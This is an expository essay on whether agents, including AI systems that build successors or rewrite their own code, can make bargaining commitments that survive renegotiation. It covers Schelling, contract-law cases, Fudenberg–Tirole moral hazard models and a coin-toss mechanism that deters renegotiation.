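# Can Artificial Agents Make Commitments That Survive Renegotiation?

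## What it means for a commitment to be immune to renegotiation

A commitment is an act that fixes what an agent (a person, firm, state or piece of software) will do later, or makes its later actions harder to change. Someone who signs a lease makes a commitment, and so does a general who burns the bridge behind his own army. Artificial agents, meaning AI systems and other programs that act on someone's behalf, may be able to commit in ways people cannot. One might rewrite its own code so that it can no longer take some action, or build a successor (an agent that acts in its place) with instructions that the successor cannot drop. The same abilities could make commitments easier to undo. An agent that can edit its code may be able to reverse the edit, and two programs may be able to reopen a deal in seconds where two firms would need weeks and lawyers.

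The idea that an agent can gain by binding itself comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

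The bet works only if it is credible, meaning that the seller has good reason to believe the buyer will stick to it. The buyer could undermine it by paying $17,000 and then refusing to hand over the $5,000. This is reneging, which means breaking a commitment without the other party's consent. The buyer, the seller and the third person could also agree to cancel the bet. This is renegotiation, which means replacing an agreement, or the outcome that commitments would produce, with the consent of everyone who is party to it. The usual defences against reneging are lawsuits, deposits and the loss of reputation, but these do little against renegotiation because everyone entitled to complain has consented.

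Economists distinguish renegotiation from limited commitment in their models. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) point out in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* that in a model of renegotiation the old contract stays available until both sides accept a new one, whereas in a model of limited commitment one side can void the contract alone. Jolls (1997) wrote in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* that lawyers had traditionally seen a contract as a means for each party to commit individually. She proposed that two parties may also want to commit jointly, to keep a contract even if both later wish to change it.

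### Two demands for 60

Suppose two artificial agents, A and B, share a resource worth 100. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or 40, say by building a successor that will insist on that amount. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they deadlock and both get 0. If both demand 40, the remaining 20 goes unclaimed. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

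| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

The case adapts one from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. In DiGiovanni's version, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and some time passes before either can verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in 60% before either learns that their demands conflict. Schelling described the same problem using two people who bargain by mail in a society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Each letter takes effect when its writer signs it, but the other person learns of it only on delivery, so both may sign incompatible final offers.

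Agents can end up there without being foolish. If B can see that A has locked in a demand for 60, B must choose between 40 and 0, and takes 40. So whoever visibly commits first gets the larger share. If neither can see the other's demand, demanding 40 guarantees 40, while demanding 60 brings 60 unless the other agent also demands 60, in which case both get 0. A can therefore expect more on average from demanding 60 whenever it thinks the chance that B will do the same is below one in three.

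If the clash happens and the resource survives, both agents hold nothing and 100 remains to be divided. Any division that gives something to both is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off, so both would gain by reopening talks. But B can work this out beforehand. If B expects a deadlock to lead to fresh talks and an even split, B gets 50 by demanding 60 and only 40 by giving way. B will therefore demand 60, and A's locked-in demand no longer gives B any reason to back down.

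A commitment can survive even if the talks might be reopened. B compares what it expects from reopening with the 40 it could have had by conceding. If the deadlock and the new talks use up 30 of the 100, and the two split the remaining 70 equally, B ends with 35 and should concede. A demand for 60 can thus survive if renegotiation uses up enough of the 100, or if it leaves the party that refused to concede no better off than conceding would have. If reopening uses up little, the loss no longer deters B. Some safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were, rely instead on limiting what the party that refuses to concede can recover.

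Two sides may also fail to reopen their commitments even when both would gain. Schelling noted that after a failed threat or a stalemate, both sides want the commitments undone but disagree about how, because different ways of undoing them lead to different outcomes. He thought that two parties in this position might be quite unable to collaborate in undoing them. In the example, A would like B's successor to retreat to 40, and B would like A's successor to do so. An agent that visibly retreats may also find that nobody believes its next demand.

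An AI could try to avoid the deadlock by making its commitment conditional, for example by demanding 60 unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that if the AI will visibly drop its demand when challenged, the other side has good reason to challenge it. The AI may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, despite the risk of deadlock.

### Which commitments need immunity

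A commitment needs to be immune to renegotiation if, when the time comes to carry it out, doing so would leave all the parties worse off than some alternative open to them. Threats are the clearest case. Schelling observed that someone who threatens mutual harm has no incentive to inflict it, either before or after the other side acts, and gains only if the threat works. Once it has failed, both sides would rather abandon it. Tough demands are similar, as the deadlock at 60 shows.

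The remaining case is less obvious, because both parties benefit from ruling out renegotiation. Some contracts give a person a reason to work hard or invest early on by prescribing something wasteful later. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, gives the example of a software developer who promises to build a website for a retailer. The retailer cannot observe how hard the developer works, so it offers a bonus that depends on the number of visitors in the first six months. The developer dislikes risk more than the retailer does. Once the site is finished, the developer can no longer affect its quality, and the bonus only exposes the developer to risk. Both would then gain by swapping it for a fixed fee. But a developer who foresees the swap has no reason to work hard, so the bonus motivates the developer only if the parties cannot replace it later.

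Davis gives another version, about investment. The retailer can see whether the site has the right look and feel but could not prove it to a judge. The parties agree that the developer will name a price at the end, and that the retailer will either pay it or walk away. This lets the developer recover the cost of doing the work well. If the retailer can refuse the price and then reopen bargaining, the developer may get too little to cover the investment, and so will not make it.

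Most promises are at risk from reneging rather than renegotiation. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go, if only the prisoner could bind himself not to talk. The kidnapper fears that the prisoner will break his promise, not that the two of them will agree to cancel it, since the kidnapper would never consent. Schelling distinguished promises from threats by who can release the person making them. A promise is made to the other party, who can waive it but doesn't want to. A threat made on those terms would be worthless because its target would waive it at once, so it has to be, in effect, a commitment to a third party whom the target cannot reach or persuade.

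Still, whether a commitment looks like a promise does not settle whether it needs immunity. Davis also considers a developer who agrees a price in March and then, in August, threatens to stop work before an October launch unless the retailer pays more. If the developer really would stop, a higher price may suit both of them at that point. But if such revisions are available, developers have reason to bluff, and to win contracts with prices below their true costs and raise them afterwards. On his analysis, an ordinary promise to deliver at a fixed price may need immunity when the other side cannot easily observe the true cost of performance and legal remedies are too weak or slow to make the threat to stop work empty.

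### Four who might reopen

Whether a commitment is immune depends on who might try to undo it. Suppose again that A has built a successor that insists on 60. The successor alone might rewrite its instructions or ignore them, which would be reneging. A's owner, the principal for whom A and its successor act, might replace or overrule the successor. A and B might agree on another division. Finally, whoever enforces the commitment might decline to hold the successor to its demand. The enforcer could be a court, a person who holds a deposit, or the people who maintain a program that pays out automatically. Later sections test the commitments of artificial agents against each of these four possibilities.

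A commitment can prevent an agent from conceding and still leave its owner free to intervene. Schelling imagines a buyer who acts for a board of directors, has authority to pay no more than $16,000, and cannot reach the board because it will not meet again for several months. The buyer cannot offer more, and the board cannot raise the limit until it meets. An owner who can send a program new instructions at any hour cannot claim to be unable to intervene, unless someone removes that power and the other side can see that it is gone.

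The house buyer's bet has a different weakness. The buyer can't cancel it alone, but the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release him, saying that the house will otherwise go for $16,000. The third person collects nothing if the house sells at that price, so he is better off accepting almost any payment. Schelling concluded that contractual commitments of this sort mostly shift the negotiation to new people. If everyone with an interest can take part, the bargaining range is the same as before. He saw two ways to make the release harder. The buyer could bet with many people, so that gathering them all costs too much, or he could deal with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating, so that no single offer could tempt it.

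### Clauses that forbid later changes

People who want a contract to be immune to their own later agreements might write that into it, but American and English courts have generally refused to enforce such clauses. The standard authority is Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion for the New York Court of Appeals in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919). The company had sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and allowed waivers and amendments only in signed writing. He bought into some neighbouring claims with a partner. The company's president and general manager consented, but not in writing, and the company later relied on the missing signature to claim his profits. Cardozo held that the spoken consent protected Beatty, writing that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" and that the clause against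 change "may be changed like any other".

The clause in that case forbade only unwritten changes. Attar and colleagues cite the case as one in which Cardozo struck down a clause "forbidding future modification", which goes further than the opinion did. Davis searched the legal databases for his 2006 article and found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce a complete ban on changes to a two-party contract. The general rule does appear in the commentary to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, which states that parties cannot by agreement prevent themselves from later varying their duties to each other. So the rule is well established, but it comes from disputes about the form a change must take. Davis knew of no jurisdiction that took the opposite view, and he thought an arbitration clause would hardly help,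 because the parties could amend that clause too.

English law now enforces clauses that require changes to a contract to be in signed writing. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising v MWB Business Exchange Centres* (2018), a tenant of serviced offices owed more than £12,000, and the trial judge found that an employee of the landlord had agreed by telephone to spread the payments. The licence required signed writing for any variation, so the Supreme Court held that the spoken agreement had no effect. Lord Sumption, for the majority, saw no reason why parties should be unable to bind themselves to a particular form for later changes. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. In his view, a contract binds for as long as one party wants it to, but the parties cannot prevent themselves from all agreeing to change it later. Neither judge suggested that the clause could survive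 a signed document removing it. The clause made renegotiation slower and easier to prove, but it did not make the licence immune to renegotiation.

Scholars disagree about whether courts should go further. Jolls argued that the law should let at least sophisticated parties write contracts that they cannot modify. Davis replied that they can already come close by agreeing that the gains from any modification will go to a trust with too many beneficiaries to buy off one by one. Schelling had suggested much the same remedy for the bet. Professional sports has a partial precedent, since several leagues have collective agreements that restrict how far a player and a team may rewrite the player's contract. Yet Davis found no sign that anyone uses the trust arrangement. He took this as evidence that very few contracting parties would gain much from immunity, which reduces their flexibility and may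 make the party who asks for it look suspect. The evidence is indirect, since lawyers may not have thought of the arrangement, but Davis doubted that they had overlooked it, because widely used financial contracts already contain its main elements.

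## Contract theory: why deals are reopened, and a contract that deters it

Economists have studied in detail the problem facing the retailer that pays a web developer by the number of visitors. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) provides the standard model. A principal hires a human worker, whom economists call the agent. She chooses between high and low effort, and he cannot see which. Later, both see whether output is good or bad. High effort makes good output more likely but does not guarantee it. Earlier models assumed that the two could commit to the contract they signed. Fudenberg and Tirole let the principal propose a new one after the worker has chosen her effort and before anyone knows the output. That interval may last for years if she has made a long-term investment decision.

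### Why pay must vary, and why the variation does not last

Like the developer, the worker dislikes risk, while the principal does not mind it. If he could see her effort, he would pay her a flat sum for working. Since he can't, her pay has to depend on output.

Suppose good output has a probability of 0.75 if she works and 0.25 if she shirks. Effort costs her 1 unit of utility (a measure of how well off she is), and turning the job down would leave her with 0. Let u_g and u_b be the utility she gets from her pay after good and bad output. She is willing to work if

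0.75u_g + 0.25u_b − 1 ≥ 0.25u_g + 0.75u_b,

which requires u_g to exceed u_b by at least 2. She takes the job only if the left-hand side is at least 0. The cheapest contract that meets both conditions sets u_g at 1.5 and u_b at −0.5. Economists call it the second-best contract, because the principal could do better still if he could see her effort.

Suppose that giving the worker a utility of u costs the principal u + e^u in money. Each extra unit of utility then costs him more than the last, which means that she dislikes risk. He pays 5.98 after good output and 0.11 after bad, or about 4.51 on average if she works. Flat pay that left her equally well off would give her a certain utility of 1 and cost him 1 + e, about 3.72. Giving her an incentive to work therefore costs him an extra 0.79 on average.

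Once she has worked, the principal gets nothing for the 0.79, and the variation in her pay only exposes her to risk, like the developer's bonus once the site is finished. The principal can offer her slightly more than 3.72 whatever the output, and both gain. But a worker who expects flat pay worth 1 ends up with 0 if she works and 1 if she shirks, so she shirks, and the principal pays 3.72 for low effort.

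Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information*, consider parties who give up some efficiency when they sign a contract in order to share a risk. Once they learn how the risk turned out, they no longer have a reason to make that sacrifice, so they reopen the deal.

### Effort only some of the time

Fudenberg and Tirole prove that no contract in their model can make it certain that the worker will work. If the principal were sure that she had worked, he would replace any risky contract with flat pay. She would foresee this and shirk, so he could not have been sure.

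Even with renegotiation, a contract can induce the worker to exert effort with some probability below one. The principal offers a menu with safe pay, meant for a worker who has shirked, and risky pay, meant for one who has worked. The worker is indifferent between working and shirking and chooses at random. In the example, the safe option gives her a utility of 0 whatever the output, and the risky option is the second-best contract.

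The principal's doubt about whether the worker worked now discourages him from renegotiating. Suppose he softens the risky option to 1.45 after good output and −0.35 after bad. A worker who has worked still expects a utility of 1 from it, and it costs him 0.14 less. But a worker who has shirked would now expect 0.1 from the risky option, so he must raise the safe option to 0.1 to keep her from switching, which costs him 0.21. He gains from the change only if he thinks the chance that she worked is above about 60%.

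For very small changes of this kind the threshold is slightly lower. Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in a working paper with the same title, give the formula. Let x be the probability of effort and c′(u) the cost to the principal of one more unit of utility, which is 1 + e^u here. The highest x that withstands renegotiation satisfies

x/(1 − x) = c′(0) × (0.75 − 0.25) / {[c′(1.5) − c′(−0.5)] × 0.75 × 0.25}.

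The right-hand side comes to about 1.38, so x is about 0.58. If good output were worth 20 more to the principal than bad output, effort would add 10 to expected output and 3.51 to expected pay, a net gain of 6.49. Losing that gain 42% of the time would cost him about 2.7 on average. The worker gets 0 with or without renegotiation, so the principal bears the whole loss. Fudenberg and Tirole find that in some cases the principal also pays the worker more than she needs to accept the job, because better-paid workers can sustain a higher probability of effort. With the cost function above, extra pay would lower that probability, so he has no reason to offer it.

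The formula also shows that the problem would disappear if the worker did not mind risk. In that case, c′ would be constant, the denominator would be zero and x would be 1. Variable pay would cost the principal nothing extra, so nobody would want to replace it.

It may seem odd that a worker would choose at random whether to work, with exactly the probabilities that suit her employer. The 1988 version explains this by assuming that workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort. Those whose dislike is below some threshold work and the others shirk, each with a definite preference. The employer cannot tell them apart, and so faces the same odds as before that a given worker has worked.

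Fudenberg and Tirole's only evidence was what they called a casual impression of how firms pay executives. Their impression was that many executives could convert a safe bonus into stock options, much as the worker in the model chooses from a menu, and that few received pay that depended on results after they retired. They conceded that the theory does not explain firings, so it cannot explain why firms would treat a dismissed executive differently from a retired one. The model shows that renegotiation can destroy incentives under stated conditions, but it does not measure how often this happens.

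The result also depends on who makes the new offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, reports that, with a single round of renegotiation, the second-best outcome fails when the principal makes the offer, as in Fudenberg and Tirole, but survives in later models by Ma and by Matthews in which the worker makes it. One reason may be that the principal has grounds to suspect that a worker who asks for flat pay has shirked. Fudenberg and Tirole had argued in 1988 that their conclusions still hold when the worker makes the offer, under a stricter test of which contracts are safe from renegotiation.

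### A private report and a coin toss

For more than thirty years, the usual conclusion was that parties who cannot rule out renegotiation must accept weaker incentives. Attar and colleagues dispute this. Fudenberg and Tirole allowed contracts in which the worker reports what she has done, but she receives no message in return. Attar and colleagues add a reply to her report and call the result a self-revealing mechanism. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns messages into payments.

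The worker signs a contract that pays the second-best amounts by default. If the principal later makes a new offer, she can send a private report saying either that he has or that he hasn't. The contract then generates a fair coin toss and shows the result only to her. If she reported no offer, the toss changes nothing. If she reported an offer, the toss raises or lowers her pay under the old contract, and the possible gain and loss in utility are equal. After seeing the result, she accepts or rejects the principal's offer.

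If she accepts, the old contract lapses, and nobody ever learns her report or the result of the coin toss. If she rejects, the old contract stands and discloses both, so that a court can check whether the principal has paid the right sum.

In the running example, a change of 1 unit of utility in each direction is enough. The table gives the old contract's terms for a worker who has worked.

| Report and toss | Utility after good output | Utility after bad output | Average utility from pay | Average cost to principal |
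|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer reported | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 4.51 |
| Offer reported, toss in her favour | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 11.55 |
| Offer reported, toss against her | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.29 |

Suppose the principal makes the offer that undid the original deal, flat pay worth 1 to the worker, and she reports it. If she loses the toss, the old contract is worth 0 to her, so she takes the flat pay. If she wins, the old contract is worth 2, so she turns the offer down. She gets 1.5 on average, against 1 if she had kept quiet, so she is better off reporting it. The principal pays 3.72 when she loses the toss and an average of 11.55 when she wins, or about 7.63 on average. He would have paid 4.51 without the offer.

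Changing the size of his offer does not help him. The least she will accept after a bad toss is flat pay worth just over 0 to her. That costs him about 1, but his average cost over both outcomes of the toss is still 6.27. An offer she would accept however the coin falls must be worth 2 to her, and it costs him 9.39. So he makes no offer. The worker expects none, reports none and keeps her default pay, which gives her the same reason to work as she had at the start. She gains nothing by reporting an offer he never made, because the raised and lowered contracts are worth 1 to her on average.

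The contract deters renegotiation because the worker knows how much it will cost the principal and he does not. She accepts his offer of new terms when the old contract has become cheap for him and refuses when it has become expensive, so he pays 3.72 to replace terms that would have cost him 1.29. Random pay alone would not deter him. Attar and colleagues show that if her pay were a lottery and neither party could see the draw before she answered his offer, the principal could do no better than in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

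The punishment costs nothing while it works, because no one triggers it. Fudenberg and Tirole's solution also relies on the principal being uncertain, but there the worker has to create the uncertainty by sometimes shirking, and the principal loses output as a result.

### What the theorem assumes

Attar and colleagues prove that the contract above has an equilibrium in which the worker always works and the principal pays the second-best amounts. In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing its own plan, given what it believes about the other. The contract also has other equilibria, because it leaves the worker indifferent between working and shirking, and between her two reports. Attar and colleagues remove these by adjusting the payments, by as little as the principal likes, so that she strictly prefers to work and to report truthfully when there has been no offer. In the full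 game, where the principal chooses the contract, the second-best outcome is then the only equilibrium outcome.

The proof uses the rules of Fudenberg and Tirole's game. The principal makes the worker one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The old contract cannot refer to that offer or to the worker's answer, since courts would treat such a term as a ban on renegotiation. The old contract binds both parties until both agree to change it, and a new contract replaces it completely. The theorem therefore needs a contract that both parties signed in advance. Agents A and B each locked in a demand for 60 on their own and have no such contract, so the theorem does not cover their deadlock.

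The principal might try to get around two of these rules by demanding an instant answer, which would leave the worker no time to report. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, an earlier version of the work, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) relied on the legal doctrine of duress, which they read as protecting a party's chance to seek advice before signing new terms. The 2026 version relies mainly on consent. The old contract gives the worker the right to report, so the principal cannot remove it unless she agrees. A court also doesn't have to check when she reported, because if the contract lets her choose the moment, she does best to wait for an offer and report before answering it, at least in equilibria where neither party acts at random.

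In the example, a worker who loses the toss and then produces bad output would owe the principal about 1.28, and many workers could not or would not pay. Attar and colleagues extend the result to a common family of utility functions with no payment below zero. They do this by weighting the coin toss so that the worker has a large chance of the lowest terms and a small chance of a very big raise. This removes the worker's debts but may increase the principal's, because the extension does not cap payments. If the principal could never afford the raise, the threat is empty. This is an inference from the construction, and it matters for any delegate with a fixed budget.

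Allowing more rounds of bargaining does not help the principal. With any finite number of rounds, the analysis reduces to the last round. For bargaining that could go on forever, Attar and colleagues assume that talks have a fixed chance of breaking down in each round, at which point the last accepted contract takes effect. They also change the punishment so that once the worker reports an offer, she cannot withdraw the report, and the toss moves her to flat pay, either high or low. Flat pay carries no risk for a further deal to remove, so there is nothing to renegotiate. They prove that the second-best outcome is an equilibrium in this setting, though they do not show that it is the only one.

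The deterrent fails if the principal leaves the old contract in place and adds a side contract. Suppose that under the side contract the worker hands back 2.26 of her 5.98 after good output and receives 3.61 on top of her 0.11 after bad output. She ends with 3.72 either way, and the principal can add a little to make her prefer this. The side contract applies only if the old one pays its default amounts, so a worker who reports the offer gets nothing from it. She therefore accepts and reports no offer.

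Attar and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a different design, in which pay varies with the worker's report only after good output. Pay after bad output is the same for every report, so a principal who sees it learns nothing about what she reported. They say this restores the second-best outcome for workers with constant relative risk aversion, but the formal analysis is not in the paper and is available only from them. This is the least secure part of the result, and it matters in practice because nothing in ordinary contract law stops two parties from signing a second agreement.

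The two versions also differ on how widely the idea applies. In 2025 the economists claimed that it extends to cases where one party hides information rather than effort, such as when a buyer does not know a supplier's costs. The parties' attitude to risk would then not matter. In the 2026 version they say only that they see no particular obstacle to this extension, and they leave a full analysis to later work.

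### The mechanism as a program

To show that the contract needs no trusted go-between, Attar and colleagues wrote it in Solidity, the usual language for smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) on the Ethereum blockchain. Everything on that blockchain is public, so the program cannot toss a coin that only the worker sees. Instead, the toss is public and the worker chooses one of three messages. One reports no offer. The other two both report an offer, but one raises her pay if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. The principal sees the result of the toss but does not know which side she chose.

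The worker posts her message scrambled by a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Later she publishes the message and the random text she mixed into it, and the program checks that together they produce the scrambled version she posted. If she never publishes them, the program makes no payment. This outcome represents her accepting a new contract.

Their worked case uses a worker whose utility is the square root of her pay. Default pay is 169 after good output and 81 after bad. A favourable toss changes these to 225 and 121, and an unfavourable one to 121 and 49. Without renegotiation the principal expects a profit of 853. By their formulas, his best new offer would leave him with at most 852. This loss is enough for the theorem, but a principal with a small outside reason to reopen the deal would still do so. Raising the stakes of the toss from 2 units of utility to 5 would cost him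 at least 22 and raise the largest possible payment from 225 to 324.

The size of the payments matters because, according to the 2025 version, two parties can reopen a smart contract without changing its code, by emptying the accounts it pays from. To prevent this, they would have to lock up enough money at the start for every payment that might fall due, including the ones meant never to happen. In the worked case, that means holding 225 for the contract's whole life to cover an average payment of 147. Attar and colleagues thought the cost would typically be prohibitive.

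They present the program as a bare proof of concept and list its gaps. The coin toss depends on whether a timestamp is odd or even, a stand-in for a proper source of randomness. The program holds no money in reserve, sets no deadlines, and accepts whatever output the principal reports, on the assumption that a court would punish him for lying. It also tosses the coin only when the principal reports the output, whereas in the theorem the worker sees the toss before she answers the offer and before anyone knows the output. A worker who decides when the output is reported already knows what her old contract will pay, so the risk that gave both sides a reason to renegotiate has gone. The code shows that a program can handle the secret message and the later disclosure, but it does not yet run the game that the theorem describes.

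### When the worker is an AI

An AI system that a firm hires for a task may be easier to inspect than a person. If the system's logs showed whether it had done the work properly, the firm could pay a flat sum for proper work, and nobody would have a reason to reopen the deal. It is also unclear whether an AI would dislike risk in the way the model requires. If it valued each unit of payment equally, it could take variable pay at no extra cost to the firm, and Fudenberg and Tirole's problem would not arise. The problem remains if the system is averse to risk and its messages are easier to read than the quality of its work is to judge.

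Secrecy matters most in that case. Attar and colleagues state that the deterrent fails if the principal can verify the worker's messages when he makes his offer. He could then offer good terms to a worker who had reported nothing and very bad terms to one who had triggered the toss. She would report nothing and accept, and the punishment would never happen. The paper does not apply this to AI systems, but it follows fairly directly that an AI worker would lose the protection if the principal could read its message logs, even if he still could not tell how hard it had worked.

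The worker might also give up the secrecy herself. In the blockchain version, she holds the random text that unlocks her message. The principal could offer her flat pay worth 1.05 if she unlocks it for him and proves that she reported no offer. In the running example, she would gain 0.05 and he would pay 3.91 instead of 4.51. Attar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the message stays private until the old contract takes effect. If this inference is right, a working version needs a message whose contents the worker cannot prove to anyone, which is a stronger requirement than keeping the principal from reading it. A program could prove what it reported if it can produce a cryptographic key or a tamper-proof log, whereas a person's word over the telephone proves very little.

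Letting the principal read the worker's code could undo a commitment that both parties wanted when they signed, if the worker can change her strategy and prove the change. Knowing her strategy does not help him by itself, because the theorem already assumes he can predict that she will report any offer worth reporting. But an AI that had finished its work could rewrite itself so that it never reported an offer, then show the principal the new code. He could safely offer flat pay, both would gain, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to work in the first place. This too is an inference, and it depends on the principal being able to confirm that the code he reads is the code that will run.

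## Delegates, successors and agents that rewrite themselves

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the worker and the principal want their contract to last because it benefits them both. Other contracts are meant to influence an outsider. A firm may promise its workers large severance payments so that a competitor expects the firm to keep its factories running. An AI system may build a successor that refuses to compromise so that its opponent gives way. Either arrangement works only if the outsider believes the insiders will not change it once it has failed to influence the outsider.

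### A contract meant to keep a rival out

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an incumbent firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. As Dewatripont and Maskin described it in 1990, the contract provides for high severance pay, which makes layoffs expensive. The firm would therefore keep employment and output high even after a competitor entered, and a competitor that expects this may stay out.

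An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. If a rival enters the market, the incumbent earns 4 if it accommodates the rival by cutting output, and 1 if it fights by keeping output high. The rival gains 1 if accommodated and loses 1 if fought. Without a contract the incumbent would accommodate, so the rival would enter. To deter entry, the incumbent promises to pay a worker 5 if it accommodates.

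| After the rival has entered | Incumbent | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incumbent accommodates and pays 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Both agree to cut the payment to 1.5, and the incumbent accommodates | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

With the payment set at 5, the incumbent does better by fighting, and a rival that expects the contract to last stays out. But suppose the rival enters anyway and cannot easily leave. The worker gets nothing if the incumbent fights, so she should accept any payment for releasing it from the contract. They gain 3 between them by cancelling, and the last row shows the payoffs if they split that gain equally. A rival that foresees this will enter. Dewatripont concluded that when the firm and its workers know the same facts, the contract does not deter entry.

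*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts financial contracts with capital investment. A firm can cancel a contract as soon as cancelling suits both parties, but it cannot easily undo the building of a large factory.

### Why private information restores some of the deterrent

Now suppose the worker does not know how much the incumbent would lose by fighting. An incumbent with high costs still earns 1 from a price war, but one with low costs earns 3. Both types earn 4 by accommodating. The incumbent learns its costs after signing, and the worker knows only that the chance of low costs is 0.6.

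The worker can still offer to reduce the payment. If she asks for just under 3, only a high-cost incumbent will accept. If she asks for just under 1, either kind will. She asks for the higher amount because it brings her about 1.2 on average (3 × 0.4), compared with about 1 for the lower amount. A low-cost incumbent then refuses and fights. The rival would therefore face a fight 60% of the time and lose 0.2 on average by entering, so it stays out.

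Dewatripont's result depends on the same kind of obstacle. After entry, the firm may keep producing more than is best for it and its workers together, because the uninformed side cannot agree to a cut in output without giving too much away to a firm that would have settled for less. Private information usually makes contracting parties worse off, but here it helps them by stopping them from undoing a contract meant to deter an outsider.

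The deterrent is only partial. If the chance of low costs were below one half, the rival would risk a fight. If it were above two thirds, the worker would do better to ask for just under 1, both kinds of incumbent would accept, and the rival would again enter. Repeated offers would also weaken the deterrent. After a refusal, the worker would infer that the incumbent probably has low costs and ask for less. If she could do so a minute later, a high-cost incumbent would have reason to refuse the first offer and wait. This point about repeated offers is an inference from the example, but Dewatripont and Maskin make the related point that private information prevents the parties from restoring the efficient outcome immediately, which is weaker than preventing it for good.

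It also matters who makes the offer. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen let the informed party, here the incumbent, propose the change. A payment of 5 then fails because neither kind of incumbent would pay it, so the worker expects nothing and accepts any small sum instead. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that in an entry game with this structure, no contract can make both kinds of incumbent fight, and the kind with more to gain from accommodating must accommodate.

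A contract with a smaller payment can still survive renegotiation. If the payment is 2.9, a high-cost incumbent pays it and accommodates, while a low-cost one fights. The low-cost incumbent would offer the worker up to 1 for permission to accommodate, but a high-cost incumbent would like the same discount. If the worker can't infer the incumbent's costs from the request, accepting means giving up a 40% chance of 2.9, worth 1.16, for at most 1, so she refuses. *Commitment without Reputation* gives a general result for contracts that the rival can see: the party that moves second gets the best payoff it can from strategies that would survive renegotiation.

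### Contracts the rival cannot see

In these examples, the rival reads the contract before it decides. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit a delegate when outsiders cannot read it. He found that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and delegate, such as motivating effort, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The outcomes are then the same as if the principal had played in person. He adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that the parties adopt only to motivate the delegate or share risk may also commit the delegate towards outsiders. For example, a buyer who knows that car dealers usually pay their staff by commission can form a view of how a salesperson will bargain without seeing the contract.

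Secrecy between the principal and the delegate can also protect a commitment. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) shows this with a bargaining game. A proposer divides 3 units and can offer the responder either 1 or 2. If the responder rejects the offer, both get 0. A responder playing for herself would accept 1, so the proposer offers 1.

Suppose she hires a delegate to respond to the offer for her. The delegate keeps any amount it accepts but must pay her 2 if it accepts an offer and 0.5 if it rejects one. If the proposer offers 1, the delegate loses 1 by accepting and 0.5 by rejecting, so it rejects. If the proposer offers 2, the delegate breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so it accepts. A proposer who expects this contract offers 2.

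After an offer of 1, the delegate and the responder could both gain by changing the contract. The delegate could accept the offer, pay her 0.8 and keep 0.2, whereas she would otherwise get 0.5. But she cannot see the proposer's offer. She knows only that the delegate wants to pay her less, and if the offer was 2, it owes her 2. She therefore refuses, and the commitment survives.

The same method fails in a game that looks similar. Two players each choose L or R, one after the other, and both get 0 unless they match. If both choose L, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose R, the payoffs are reversed. The second player wants to be known for always choosing R. Her delegate must pay her 2 for choosing R and at least 3 for choosing L, or it would choose L whenever the first player did. If the first player chooses L, the delegate loses 2 by choosing R, because it gets nothing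 from the game and still owes her 2. It therefore offers to pay her 2.5 whichever move it makes, then chooses L and loses only 1.5. The offer gives her more than 2 whatever the first player did, so she accepts, and the commitment doesn't deter the first player from choosing L.

The two games differ in how much the delegate can afford to pay the principal. In the bargaining game, a delegate with a poor offer can pay at most 1.5, less than the 2 she expects, before it would do better to reject the offer. In the matching game, it can pay up to 3, enough to win her consent even if she suspects it of lying. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) add in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that the principal must remain unable to verify the other side's move even after the game ends. If she could verify it later, the contract could depend on it, and she and the delegate could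 safely agree to give way.

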